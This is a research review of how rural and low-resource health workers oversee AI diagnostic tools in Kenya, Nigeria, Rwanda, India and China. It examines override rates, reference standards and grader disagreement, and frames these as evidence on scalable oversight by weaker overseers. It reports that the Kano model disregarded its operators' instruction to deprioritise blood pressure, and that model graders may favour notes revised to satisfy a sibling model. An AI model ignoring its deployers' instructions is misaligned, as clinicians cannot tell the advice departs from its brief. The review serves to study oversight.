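# When the human overseer knows less than the system: evidence from diagnostic aids in rural and low-resource health care

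## Health workers who must check tools that may know more than they do

Countries with few doctors rely on health workers with far shorter training for much of their basic medical care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Developers have tried for decades to fill this gap with software. *The Application of Medical Artificial Intelligence Technology in Rural Areas* (Guo and Li, 2018) describes a system from 1998 for Indian rural clinics that had no physician. Such decision support tools suggest or check a diagnosis, test, treatment or referral, and the health worker makes the final decision. The health worker is therefore responsible for catching the software's mistakes, even though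 the newest tools may know more medicine than they do.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a consultation in Nairobi. Vyonne Njeri, who sees patients on her own, examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. Software that was checking her notes in the background displayed a yellow box advising her to check the boy's heart, because his heart rate was high. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on, so she had to decide for herself whether to follow the advice. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have sent him home without the alert.

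The advice was right, and Njeri could check it quickly by using a stethoscope to tell whether the heart needed a closer look. She did not need to know more cardiology than the software. A worker can rarely test advice to start or stop a drug in thirty seconds, so she has to judge it on its merits with whatever training she has.

### Who does the checking

Training varies widely. India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who each serve about 1,000 people. They get three to four weeks of initial training, according to *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024). Their supervisors, the auxiliary nurse-midwives, get 18 months. In Lesotho, villagers elect a lay person who becomes a part-time community health worker after a six-week course. Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues (2026), in *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support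 for uncontrolled hypertension*, had such workers prescribe blood pressure pills and adjust the dose themselves, guided by a tool.

Nigeria's community health extension workers hold a three-year diploma that covers outreach, basic curative care, maternal health and referral. A nurse or physician officially supervises them, but in rural posts they are often the main provider (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). Kenya's clinical officers, Njeri among them, deliver most of the country's primary care. They train for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship. A clinical officer has trained more than fifty times as long as an ASHA, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

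The training of China's village doctors is harder to judge. They run clinics in rural villages, often without a medical degree. Guo and Li describe three-year vocational routes into medicine for people who have finished middle or high school, and report that about half of China's physicians in 2014 had less than a bachelor's degree, most of them in rural areas. Those figures cover physicians in general and may overstate or understate the education of village doctors. Gerber and colleagues say, however, that village doctors have substantially more medical education than community health workers in most other countries. Village doctors should also get AI diagnostic tools soon, since China aims to have them throughout its primary care facilities by 2030, according to *Facilitators and barriers to implementing AI-assisted diagnostic systems in primary healthcare services* (Mu, Li and colleagues,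 2026).

Drug shop dispensers sell medicines and in many places also advise customers on what to take. The length of training they must have differs from country to country.

### Three kinds of tool

The oldest kind of tool still in wide use is the rule-based protocol. Experts write a decision tree, programmers put it on a phone or tablet, and the worker answers questions until the tree reaches an action. Rwanda has put its national protocol for community health workers into an app of this sort. In *Empowering Community Health Workers With Scripted Medicine* (2025), Staehelin, Schmid and colleagues, who helped design the Lesotho programme, distinguish several ways such a tool can steer its user. It can recommend a step, restrict the choices (by hiding a drug the patient does not tolerate, for example), or require a step. They argue that the tool should require steps where patient safety is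 at stake and only recommend them elsewhere. Under that design, the worker has the least room to disagree where a mistake would do the most harm, and the safety of those steps depends on whoever wrote the rules.

Developers build trained classifiers differently, by showing a program many labelled examples, such as chest X-rays or heart sounds, from which it learns a statistical pattern that nobody wrote down. The worker usually sees a label or a number. Nikale's *Nashik Launches AI-Powered Heart Screening Campaign* (2026) reports that health staff in the Indian city of Nashik have learned to screen children for heart defects with an AI stethoscope. Related tools estimate measurements instead of naming a disease. The New Indian Express' *Andhra to leverage AI for neonatal care* (2026) describes a state pilot that records a newborn's weight, height and head circumference without anyone touching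 the child. AI screening for tuberculosis has also reached Indian villages, according to CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026).

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest of these tools. They read and write free text, so they can comment on almost any case. Njeri's tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each time the clinician finishes a key part of the record and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician may leave unread. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. In Kano, Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues had health workers write a complete plan first, send it to a model for comment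 and then revise it. ASHABot answers health workers' questions on WhatsApp from a library that doctors have curated. When the library holds no answer, the bot forwards the question to several nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training compared with the health workers' four weeks, and sends back the majority view.

All three kinds can be wrong. A rule-based tool mostly goes wrong where its authors left a gap or copied an outdated guideline. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, worry that the Rwandan decision tree handles unusual cases badly. But a doctor can read the tree before release and find the missing branch. A classifier may fail on a noisy recording or an unfamiliar kind of patient, and because nobody can read it as they would a decision tree, its makers will learn of the failure only if they happen to test for it.

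Language models fail in the widest range of unexpected ways. In ASHABot's pilot, the translation step turned the Hindi word "ASHA" into the English word "hope", and the bot could not interpret the question and replied that it did not know. That error was harmless, but Ramjee and colleagues also traced three more serious wrong answers to discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent dosages. A rule-based tool could have inherited this kind of error just as easily.

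In the Kano study, the researchers instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority and to raise it only alongside signs of severe heart trouble. Yet the sample reply they print, for a patient with a joint problem in the leg, puts blood pressure first. The reading was 163/107, and the model advised measuring it again and reconsidering naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure further. Many doctors would agree with that advice, but it didn't follow the instructions, and a health worker reading the reply had no way to know that.

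In these studies, "knowing less" means knowing less medicine. A language model has only the worker's note about a patient she has met, so she might catch an error because she saw something she left out of the note.

### Four outcomes and one number

An override is a decision not to follow the tool's advice. Health workers can override good advice as well as bad, so although overrides are easy to count, a high count does not necessarily show vigilance. Telling good advice from bad requires a reference standard, which is a judgement or test result that settles whether the advice was right. Each piece of advice then falls into one of four categories: right and followed, right and overridden, wrong and followed, or wrong and overridden.

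| | Worker follows the advice | Worker overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Patient gets the benefit of the tool | Under-reliance: good advice lost |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error reaches the patient | Worker stops the error |

Njeri's consultation belongs in the top left cell. If she had ignored the yellow box, it would have belonged in the top right, and quite possibly nobody would have found out, because the boy would have been sent home with a diagnosis of a cold.

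The follow rate is the share of advice that the worker carries out. Discrimination compares two follow rates:

*discrimination = follow rate for right advice − follow rate for wrong advice*

Suppose a tool gives 120 pieces of advice, 100 right and 20 wrong. Worker A follows 80 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Both rates are 80%, so A's discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is zero even though A overrode the tool 24 times. A worker who follows all the advice, or none of it, also scores zero. Worker B follows 80 of the right ones but only 4 of the wrong ones, or 80% and 20%, for a discrimination of 60 percentage points.

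Even B may do no better than a worker who follows all of the tool's advice. She stopped 16 errors but rejected 20 pieces of good advice, so if every mistake harms the patient equally, following everything would have done slightly better. Improving on the tool gets harder as the tool gets better, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice to lose. B's choices could still do more good than harm if the errors she stopped included a few dangerous prescriptions and the good advice she rejected was mostly reminders about diet. Discrimination above zero is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for an overseer to add safety by choosing among pieces of advice.

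Real cases fit the table less neatly, because workers often carry out only part of a recommendation and some advice makes no difference either way. The reference standard is a larger difficulty. Menon and colleagues plan to have panels of Rwandan general practitioners judge each referral twice, once from the transcript of the visit alone and once knowing how the patient fared over the next 5 or 14 days. A referral can be sensible on the day but unnecessary in hindsight, in which case the two judgments would put it in different cells of the table. In Kano, doctors who only read the notes seem to have valued the advice on blood pressure more highly than the doctors who had met the patients.

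This evidence matters to AI safety researchers, who expect people to go on approving the work of AI systems after those systems have overtaken them. They call the study of how to do this well scalable oversight. It centers on the weak overseer, someone who must approve or reject an output while knowing less about the matter than the system does. Laboratory experiments usually have to create this gap in knowledge artificially, but it already exists in a village clinic, where patients are waiting and mistakes have real consequences. Stronger overseers can't easily take over the checking, because it would be expensive. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, calculated the cost of having experts check one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers. Even at a tenth of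 what the study paid its own evaluators, the cost would be more than 13 million US dollars a year.

### Which of the evidence is rural

The Lesotho trial used a rule-based tool in 103 villages. In more than half of those with participants, people had to cross a mountain or a river or travel over ten kilometres to reach a health facility. Ramjee and colleagues gave their chatbot to 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Salumbar district, Rajasthan, where a single nurse-midwife looks after ASHAs in several villages. In Rwanda, Menon and colleagues chose Nyabihu, a largely rural district, and Musanze, which mixes rural and semi-urban communities, and kept the model's output out of patient care. Rutunda and colleagues collected cases that community health workers in four districts had described in voice recordings, so their study tested answers rather than live consultations. The Chinese research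 covers village clinics and, in the study by Mu and colleagues, farming and herding areas with fewer than 1.5 health workers per 1,000 people.

The largest studies of language models in live clinics took place in cities. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu county. Abaluck and colleagues studied 660 patient visits at two private clinics in the city of Kano, which are better staffed than a typical Nigerian public clinic. A physician saw and treated every patient there. The health workers only wrote plans, and they knew that no patient would receive the care they proposed.

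Staff in these city clinics hold the same qualifications as many of their rural colleagues, which is the best reason to take the urban results seriously elsewhere. A community health extension worker in Kano, for example, has the same diploma as one who runs a health post alone. But a city clinic with a laboratory can check doubtful advice with a test, and a colleague may be nearby to consult. The results are even harder to apply to workers with only a few weeks of training, such as ASHAs. If medical knowledge helps people spot bad advice, the city studies probably overstate how much of it an ASHA would catch.

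A trial closer to the missing case has begun in Nigeria. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a toll-free phone line on which a language model answers questions aloud. The line is for extension workers in Kano and Oyo states who may have no computer, smartphone or internet connection.

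## Establishing who knows more, and by what standard

A health worker is a weak overseer only if the tool's answers are more accurate than hers on the question being judged. This is hard to show because someone must first decide what the right answer was. Researchers in Rwanda, China, Nigeria and Kenya have used senior doctors, clinical guidelines, laboratory tests and other language models as the reference standard, and these sometimes disagree about the same patient.

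### Written questions in Rwanda

The clearest result in the models' favour comes from Rwanda. Rutunda and colleagues asked 101 community health workers to describe typical cases, each with a question for a clinician. The workers recorded 7,143 questions on a phone app in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses were told to reject any that were inaudible, badly structured or too lacking in detail to answer, and they removed 1,534, leaving 5,609. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered nearly all of these, and so did five language models.

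Six senior doctors then graded the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm, omissions and understanding of local conditions. Two graders scored each answer separately and met to discuss any gap of more than one point. The researchers dropped 18 questions the graders could not agree on. In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners on all eleven criteria, by an average of 0.83 points and by at least 0.38 on each. Even the weakest model, Meditron-70B, scored higher than the clinicians.

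Four of the five models scored only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda, the workers' own language, and still scored higher than the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda.

The study compares models with the clinicians a community health worker might phone for advice, and did not grade the workers themselves. That the workers know less than the models is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Menon and colleagues relied on it when they planned their follow-up. They assumed that general practitioners are right in 73.3% of cases, compared with about 92% for the best model, and used the same 73.3% as a probably generous estimate for community health workers.

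The nurses' filtering is a bigger limitation. A worker who doesn't know which symptom matters may well leave it out, and the nurses were told to remove questions with such gaps before the models were tested. The scores therefore measure how well the models answer once somebody has described the case properly.

### Acted patients in China

A test is harder for a chatbot that has to ask its own questions. Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) used simulated patients in *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*. These are healthy people who learn a script and present the same illness each time. One script described asthma and the other unstable angina, a dangerous type of heart-related chest pain. The researchers knew the correct diagnosis in advance because they had written the illness into the script, and they took the correct treatment from Chinese guidelines.

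The simulated patients held 384 consultations with ERNIE Bot 3.5, a popular Chinese chatbot, and 40 each with ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They also made 40 visits to primary care doctors in Luohe, a mid-sized city in Henan province with a network of community centres and township clinics.

| | Luohe doctors | ERNIE Bot | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 25% | 77% | 93% | 100% |
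| First diagnosis correct | 25% | 56% | 75% | 90% |
| At least one correct drug | 10% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 35% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Average share of tests that were unnecessary | 15% | 44% | 45% | 50% |
| At least one unsuitable drug | 20% | 58% | 68% | 60% |
| Average share of drugs that were unsuitable | 18% | 25% | 18% | 16% |

The usual scoring rule in such studies gives full credit if any diagnosis or drug on the list is right. The doctors prescribed 0.65 drugs per visit and DeepSeek almost six, so DeepSeek had many more chances to include a correct drug, and also a bad one. Si and colleagues therefore also scored the first diagnosis alone, and the chatbots still led, but by less.

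The gap in accuracy between doctors and chatbots nearly disappeared for one disease, angina, and one chatbot, ERNIE Bot. The doctors identified angina in 56% of their visits, and ERNIE Bot identified it in 57% on its first diagnosis. The doctors identified asthma in none of their visits. These figures are rough because there were only about 20 visits per disease, but they suggest that who knows more can differ between two common illnesses in the same clinic.

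Si and colleagues write that the proportions of unnecessary tests and drugs were very comparable between chatbots and doctors. Their figures support this for drugs, but the chatbots' share of unnecessary tests was about three times the doctors'. A patient in a poor district may have to pay for those tests or travel to get them.

A person overseeing one of these chatbots would mostly have to remove unsuitable drugs from its list. The list nearly always included the correct drug, usually with several others, and in more than half of consultations at least one drug on it was unsuitable. Doctors who prescribed a correct drug in one visit out of ten may not know which ones to remove. The comparison did not include village doctors. The models are also old, and newer ones have probably widened the gap in diagnosis.

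### Two plans and a second examination in Kano

Real patients don't follow a script with a known right answer, so researchers need another way to establish it. In the Kano study, Abaluck and colleagues asked the physician who treated each patient to judge the health worker's plans as well. Between January and May 2025, 21 community health extension workers saw the 660 patients, and each worker saw 25 to 40 of them.

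The worker's first plan listed the tests she would order and the drugs she would give, including any that depended on a test result. The researchers kept this plan and the version she revised after the model's comments, so they could compare the two for each patient. They told the workers that the model might be wrong and to adopt only advice they agreed with.

The patient then repeated the whole story to the physician, who ordered tests and made a separate diagnosis. Afterwards, research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms. That evening or the next day, the physician read all the results, updated the treatment plan and graded the worker's two versions, labelled only A and B.

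On the grading form, physicians judged whether each plan was completely appropriate for the patient and what would have happened if the patient had received it. They also estimated how much healthy life the patient would lose, using a scale with worked examples. On this scale, a child loses about five hours of healthy life from an unnecessary antibiotic and eleven weeks from untreated malaria.

Because of a software fault, the physicians always saw the unaided plan first until 25 February. They tended to grade whichever plan they read first more harshly, so those early grades would have biased the comparison in the model's favour. The researchers kept only the grades from later visits, which left 450 patients, but used all 660 visits for comparisons that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

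### Four verdicts on the same plans

The physicians found an error in 64% of the unaided plans. After the model's advice, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, well within the range of chance. About 43% of plans missed a diagnosis that needed treatment, and the advice did not change that. The share of plans with a missing drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share with missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. Tests that the physician thought useless rose from 8 to about 10 per hundred patients. The model may have prevented a few of the most harmful plans, but that effect was about one percentage point and statistically borderline.

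The workers altered their prescriptions for more than half the patients, so these small changes did not come from ignoring the model. After 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care, but the physicians' grades hardly support that view.

The 64% figure probably overstates how little the workers knew. It counted small errors, such as failing to advise rest, and patients may have told the physician things they had not told the worker. The workers also said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. A worker who refers a patient she can't treat recognises the limits of her knowledge, as an overseer must be able to do.

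Abaluck and colleagues also compared the plans item by item with the physician's own, without having anyone grade them. Of the unaided plans, 81% included something the physician had not prescribed, and 66% omitted something the physician had prescribed. Both figures fell by just over one percentage point after the advice.

Three academic doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano saw more improvement in the assisted plans than the physicians who had met the patients. Two of the three reviewed each of 59 cases, which the researchers had picked because the physician had rated the unaided plan as very harmful or had rated the two versions very differently. The academics found errors in 63% of the unaided plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the assisted ones. For the same patients, the physicians recorded a fall of 4 percentage points, which could easily be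 due to chance.

With so few patients, chance could also explain part of the difference between 16 points and 4. It is a less convincing explanation for why the two groups preferred different plans. The academics judged the assisted plan less harmful in 38% of their reviews and the unaided plan less harmful in 13%. The physicians leaned slightly the other way, favoring the assisted plan in 34% of theirs and the unaided plan in 41%.

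Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure, which the model often flagged and the academics thought well worth treating. The academics had four years of specialist training and may have understood the long-term danger better than the clinic physicians did. But the physicians had talked to the patients, and may have judged that someone who came about a sore leg would not keep taking pills for blood pressure. We can't tell from the study which group was right, because nobody followed the patients for the years needed to find out.

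Laboratory tests avoid these differences of opinion, though they covered only three conditions. The next table shows how many patients with each condition the worker or physician would have tested, and how many tests would have come back negative. Patients with neither relevant symptoms nor a test result count as negative.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the comparison | 575 | 354 | 449 |
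| Patients who had the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| **Cases tested:** worker alone | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Worker with model | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| **Negative tests:** worker alone | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Worker with model | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The model's advice reduced negative malaria tests by 22, which was useful because the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare. But the advice added 13 negative urine tests and 23 negative anaemia tests, and found only one more case of each condition. The tests cost about 50 cents, so a clinic might accept many negative results to find one sick patient. The advice did not significantly change whether patients would have received the right treatment for these three conditions.

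With only 15 cases each of malaria and urinary infection, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in finding them. The anaemia result is more informative because the workers alone would have missed 45 of 49 cases, which left plenty of room for improvement, and with the model they found one more.

The one malaria case that dropped out did so because the worker misapplied the model's advice. The advice, which was sound, was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. She instead removed the test and left the malaria drug in the plan. A reader looking only at the model's output would not have found the problem.

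The table also casts doubt on using the physicians as the reference standard. They would have missed 6 of the 15 malaria cases and 45 of the 49 cases of anaemia. If the physician's plan were the standard, a test that found one of those six malaria cases would count as a mistake. The workers did better than the physicians on malaria, but only by testing more than half of the patients.

### Judging care from the notes

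To measure how AI Consult affected the quality of care in Nairobi, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, grade the records of 5,666 visits. The physicians never met the patients and did not know which clinicians had used the tool. The researchers trained the physicians by video call and gave them examples of what each grade meant. Two physicians independently graded each of 1,387 records so that the researchers could check how well they agreed.

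They agreed weakly. The usual measure is kappa, which removes the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. Two readers who agree on 70% of records when chance alone would produce 60% have a kappa of 0.25. The Kenyan readers' values ran from 0.22 to 0.29. In Kano, the kappas for the clinic physicians and the academics were even lower on whether a plan would cause short-term harm, at 0.03 and 0.06. On long-term harm, they were about the same as the Kenyan readers'.

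Random mistakes by readers weaken their agreement and make a tool's benefit look smaller than it is, so weak agreement does not by itself exaggerate the benefit. Suppose clinicians make errors in 40% of visits without a tool and 30% with it, and that readers miss the errors in a fifth of the visits that have them and wrongly report errors in a fifth of the visits that don't. The readers would then report errors in 44% and 38% of visits, and the true gap of 10 points would look like 6. Such mistakes may also have hidden some of the benefit in the Kano physicians' grades.

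More worryingly, readers may make mistakes in the tool's favour. A reader who has only the record must use it both to learn about the patient and to judge the care. If the clinician failed to notice that a child was drowsy, the record does not mention it, and the plan may look sensible. A tool that reads the same record can point out a missing detail or a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms. Once the clinician fixes these, the record is more complete and consistent, and the reader grades it higher, whether or not the patient received better care.

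Sometimes a better record does mean better care. Penda set its tool to give a red alert when vital signs were missing, and a clinician who responds by taking the child's temperature improves the care as well as the notes. But someone reading the notes would give the same credit to a clinician who recorded advice she never gave the mother.

In the Rwandan study, Rutunda and colleagues thought their graders favoured the models' long, structured answers over the clinicians' short ones. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including what was important. Some of that gap must be real, since a short answer can leave out a danger sign. But a health worker in a patient's home may find three sentences more useful than a page, and the grading did not test which she would act on correctly. The same caution applies to *Evaluating Frontline Health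 Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, by Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, in which 36 Nigerian doctors, nurses and community health workers answered patients' questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the assisted answers as more accurate, complete and empathetic.

But good writing can't fully explain why the Kano academics preferred the assisted plans. They had the physician's notes and all the test results, so they knew much of what the physician had learned. They also had a specific medical reason, the blood pressure.

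Korom and colleagues also tried language models as graders. Treatment errors fell by 22% when GPT-4.1 graded, compared with 13% when physicians did, and diagnostic errors fell by 19% compared with 16%. GPT-4.1 may have graded more consistently, so that random mistakes hid less of the true effect. Or it may favor the same kinds of notes as GPT-4o, the model behind the tool. Both models come from OpenAI, and clinicians had revised their notes until GPT-4o no longer flagged problems. Either explanation would produce higher figures, so the figures can't show which is right.

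Grading by a model does not always show a benefit. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the Kano plans, and its grades, like the physicians', showed only small reductions in harm that could have been due to chance. GPT-5 predicted short-term harm from 96% of the unaided plans, compared with the physicians' 52%, and when almost every plan is graded as harmful, there is little room for the grades to show an improvement.

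### What never reaches the model

Grades like these leave out what the worker learns by meeting the patient. One conversation that Si and colleagues print shows how much this can matter. The asthma script gave the patient a history of allergic rhinitis, an important clue, but when ERNIE Bot asked about allergies, the simulated patient said there were none. The chatbot diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease instead of asthma, and the drugs it listed included ibuprofen, which can trigger attacks in some people with asthma. Its medical knowledge may have been adequate, but it had no way to discover that the answer about allergies was wrong, whereas a doctor in the room might have noticed the patient's runny nose.

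Real users probably cause more of these problems than well-prepared users do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* replaced human participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better on average than real people using the same models, and their scores only weakly predicted the real people's scores.

Abaluck and colleagues tested whether poor notes caused the poor advice in Kano. For each patient, they built a synthetic note that kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan but replaced her account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's. They sent this note to the model with the original instructions. GPT-5 then sorted the recommendations by whether following them would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's or further from it.

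Given the worker's own notes, the model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 2.0 would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 1.3 would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. For drugs and tests alone, about as many changes would have moved the plan closer as further away. That is better than guessing, since most changes picked at random would move a plan further from the physician's. But a worker who received advice about a drug or a test had little reason to assume that the model was more likely than she was to agree with a physician.

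The physician's observations helped the model a little, mostly with tests. Test recommendations that moved the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that moved it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Advice on drugs barely changed. Overall, the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

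This test favoured the model, because physicians write down what seems important to them and their notes should already point towards their plans. The small improvement therefore suggests that gaps in the workers' notes explain only a minor part of the disagreement. However, the physicians' notes may also have had gaps, and the model was still responding to the worker's diagnosis, which could have skewed its answers. The model and the physicians may also have reached different conclusions from the same facts, in which case the physicians were not necessarily right.

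Some local knowledge can reach the model if somebody writes it down. The instructions in Kano listed the seven tests the clinics could run, ruled out imaging and stated that patients rarely came back for a second visit. In Nairobi, clinicians told Penda's staff during the first month that the tool was recommending tests the clinics did not have, and the staff rewrote its instructions. The Rwandan graders scored the models above local clinicians even on understanding of local context, so the models evidently have a good deal of general information about the country. They are less likely to have information about which drug ran out yesterday, or whether a patient needs her husband's permission to travel to the hospital.

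Menon and colleagues designed their Rwandan study to reduce the information lost between consultation and note. Community health workers record the whole conversation with each patient, with a target of 800 consultations, and the model receives a translated transcript with the worker's decision removed. Panels of general practitioners then judge the worker's and the model's referral decisions for the same patient, which allows the direct comparison that the earlier Rwandan dataset lacks. The transcript will also include details that a worker might not have thought worth writing down, but it will omit anything nobody says aloud, such as that a child is pale.

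## Counting how often advice is followed, changed or ignored

A clinic can count how often health workers override a tool's advice without deciding who was right. It needs only a record of what the tool advised and what the worker did next, and most software keeps both. The override rate is therefore one of the easiest figures to report about an overseer, but it depends heavily on what researchers count as a piece of advice and when they treat the worker's decision as final.

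### Two rates from the same visits

Abaluck and colleagues compared the Kano workers' plans from before and after the model's comments and found that the workers had changed the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. These percentages do not measure how much of the model's advice the workers followed, because a plan counts as revised if the worker changes a single drug, however many suggestions the model made, and even if the model did not suggest that change.

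The researchers also counted how many individual recommendations the workers followed. They had GPT-5 split the model's comments into separate items, exclude those that recommended no change to the plan, and label each of the rest as followed or ignored. By this count, the workers followed 34% of the suggested changes, or about 1.3 out of 3.8 per patient, even though they revised their prescriptions for more than half of their patients.

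The follow rate also varied with the kind of advice. Workers made 44% of the suggested changes to drugs and 45% of those to tests, but only 25% of those to the advice they would give the patient and about 22% of those to the account of symptoms and examination. The last figure may be low because acting on these suggestions properly meant going back to the patient, whereas a worker can change a drug on a screen in seconds. A tool that gave more of its advice about symptoms would probably have a lower follow rate, even if workers were just as willing to take advice.

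Partial following makes the count even less certain. The model's sample reply for the patient with the sore leg advised measuring the blood pressure again and reconsidering the naproxen. A worker who repeats the measurement but keeps the drug has followed half of the advice if researchers count items, none of it if they require the whole reply, and all of it if they accept any change. GPT-5 could label advice only as followed or ignored. A third label for partial following would have helped. So would a fourth for cases like that of the worker who deleted a malaria test after the model advised her to make sure it was positive.

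Asking workers to report the tool's mistakes gives a very different result. The Kano workers reported an error by the model after 0.5% of visits, or about three of 642. Yet when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the model's feedback had contained errors. Workers had to explain each reported error in writing, which Abaluck and colleagues suspect discouraged reporting. A clinic that relied on such reports would conclude that its staff almost never disagreed with the tool.

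The revised plan in Kano was final because the worker's part in the study ended there. In a working clinic, the record may still change after the decision has taken effect. Korom and colleagues found that some Nairobi clinicians wrote up their visits late, so a patient might already have gone to collect the medicine when the tool commented on the prescription. If the clinician then corrected the note, the log would show that she had followed the advice, but the patient would have gone home with the original drug. The pharmacy's record of what it dispensed would be better evidence of whether the advice changed the treatment.

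### How AI Consult raises an alert

The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button and chose which part of the visit they wanted comments on. They did this in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases and scored 85 of the replies 4 or 5 out of 5. It found no unsafe replies but noted many cases in which the clinician had not acted on correct and usable advice.

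The 60% is a rate of use, and a clinician who never asks has not overridden anything. To find how often advice affects care, one has to multiply the two rates:

*share of visits in which the clinician acts on advice = share in which she asks × share of those in which she acts*

If Penda's clinicians had acted on the advice in half of the visits where they asked for it, the tool would have influenced 30% of all visits. Counting only the visits with a request would have given a figure of 50%.

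Penda made the model's check automatic in January 2025. The new version sends the notes to the model whenever the clinician moves out of one of five fields in the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs. Penda had first tried running the check only when the patient was about to go to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

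Penda added the green tick after clinicians kept pausing to see whether a yellow or red alert was coming. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert, but they don't have to follow its advice. If they change the note, the software sends it to the model again and shows a new colour. In one example from Korom and colleagues, a clinician removed an unnecessary antibiotic after a red alert.

Small faults in this design could have changed the override rate without any change in the clinicians' judgement. In early tests, the software treated closing a red alert as a sign that the clinician had finished the field she was working on, so it checked her half-written notes and often produced another red alert. Penda fixed this before launch. It also made the tool more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because clinicians begin to ignore alerts when they see too many. After launch, staff who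 sat in on consultations found that replies arrived too late to be useful, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

### Visits left in red

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal in any category was red. Half of the clinicians in each clinic could see the alerts. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", in which the model checked every note and the software stored its replies without showing them to anyone in the consultation.

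At the start of the rollout, clinicians who saw the alerts and clinicians whose alerts were hidden both left 35 to 40% of their visits in red, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. The rate among clinicians who saw alerts fell to 20% only after Penda sped up the tool and began coaching them. The rate in the other group stayed at about 40%.

At Penda, 60 to 65% of visits ended without a red signal, but clinicians who had never seen an alert did about as well. Without that hidden group, Penda could easily have misread the figure as showing that its staff were dealing with most of the serious problems the tool raised. A hidden run can also produce evidence before a tool goes into use, which is the purpose of the "silent" trial of language models in Rwanda described in PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*.

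The hidden group also helps to explain the later fall. Between 45 and 50% of its visits had a red signal in at least one category at the first check, but only about 40% ended with one, so some problems disappeared as clinicians completed their notes. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits that started red had dropped to 35% by the end. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about half of the 20-point gap between the groups came from clinicians correcting their notes after a red alert, and the other half from notes that never set off an alert.

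Even with this comparison, a high left-in-red rate has several possible causes. Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians may not have seen the alert, may have seen it but not read it, or may have read it and decided against it. Clinicians exercised judgement only in the last case. In the first month, when replies came slowly, many clinicians had probably moved on before the alert appeared.

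A low rate of visits left in red is ambiguous too, since a clinician can turn a signal green by rewording the note. Penda also told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues', which gave them a reason to clear alerts whether or not they agreed. By the end of the study, the clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red, down from about 20%. Penda hoped for this result, but a clinician who obeyed every alert without thinking would also have a rate of zero. The rate among the clinicians who ignored the most alerts began to worsen again.

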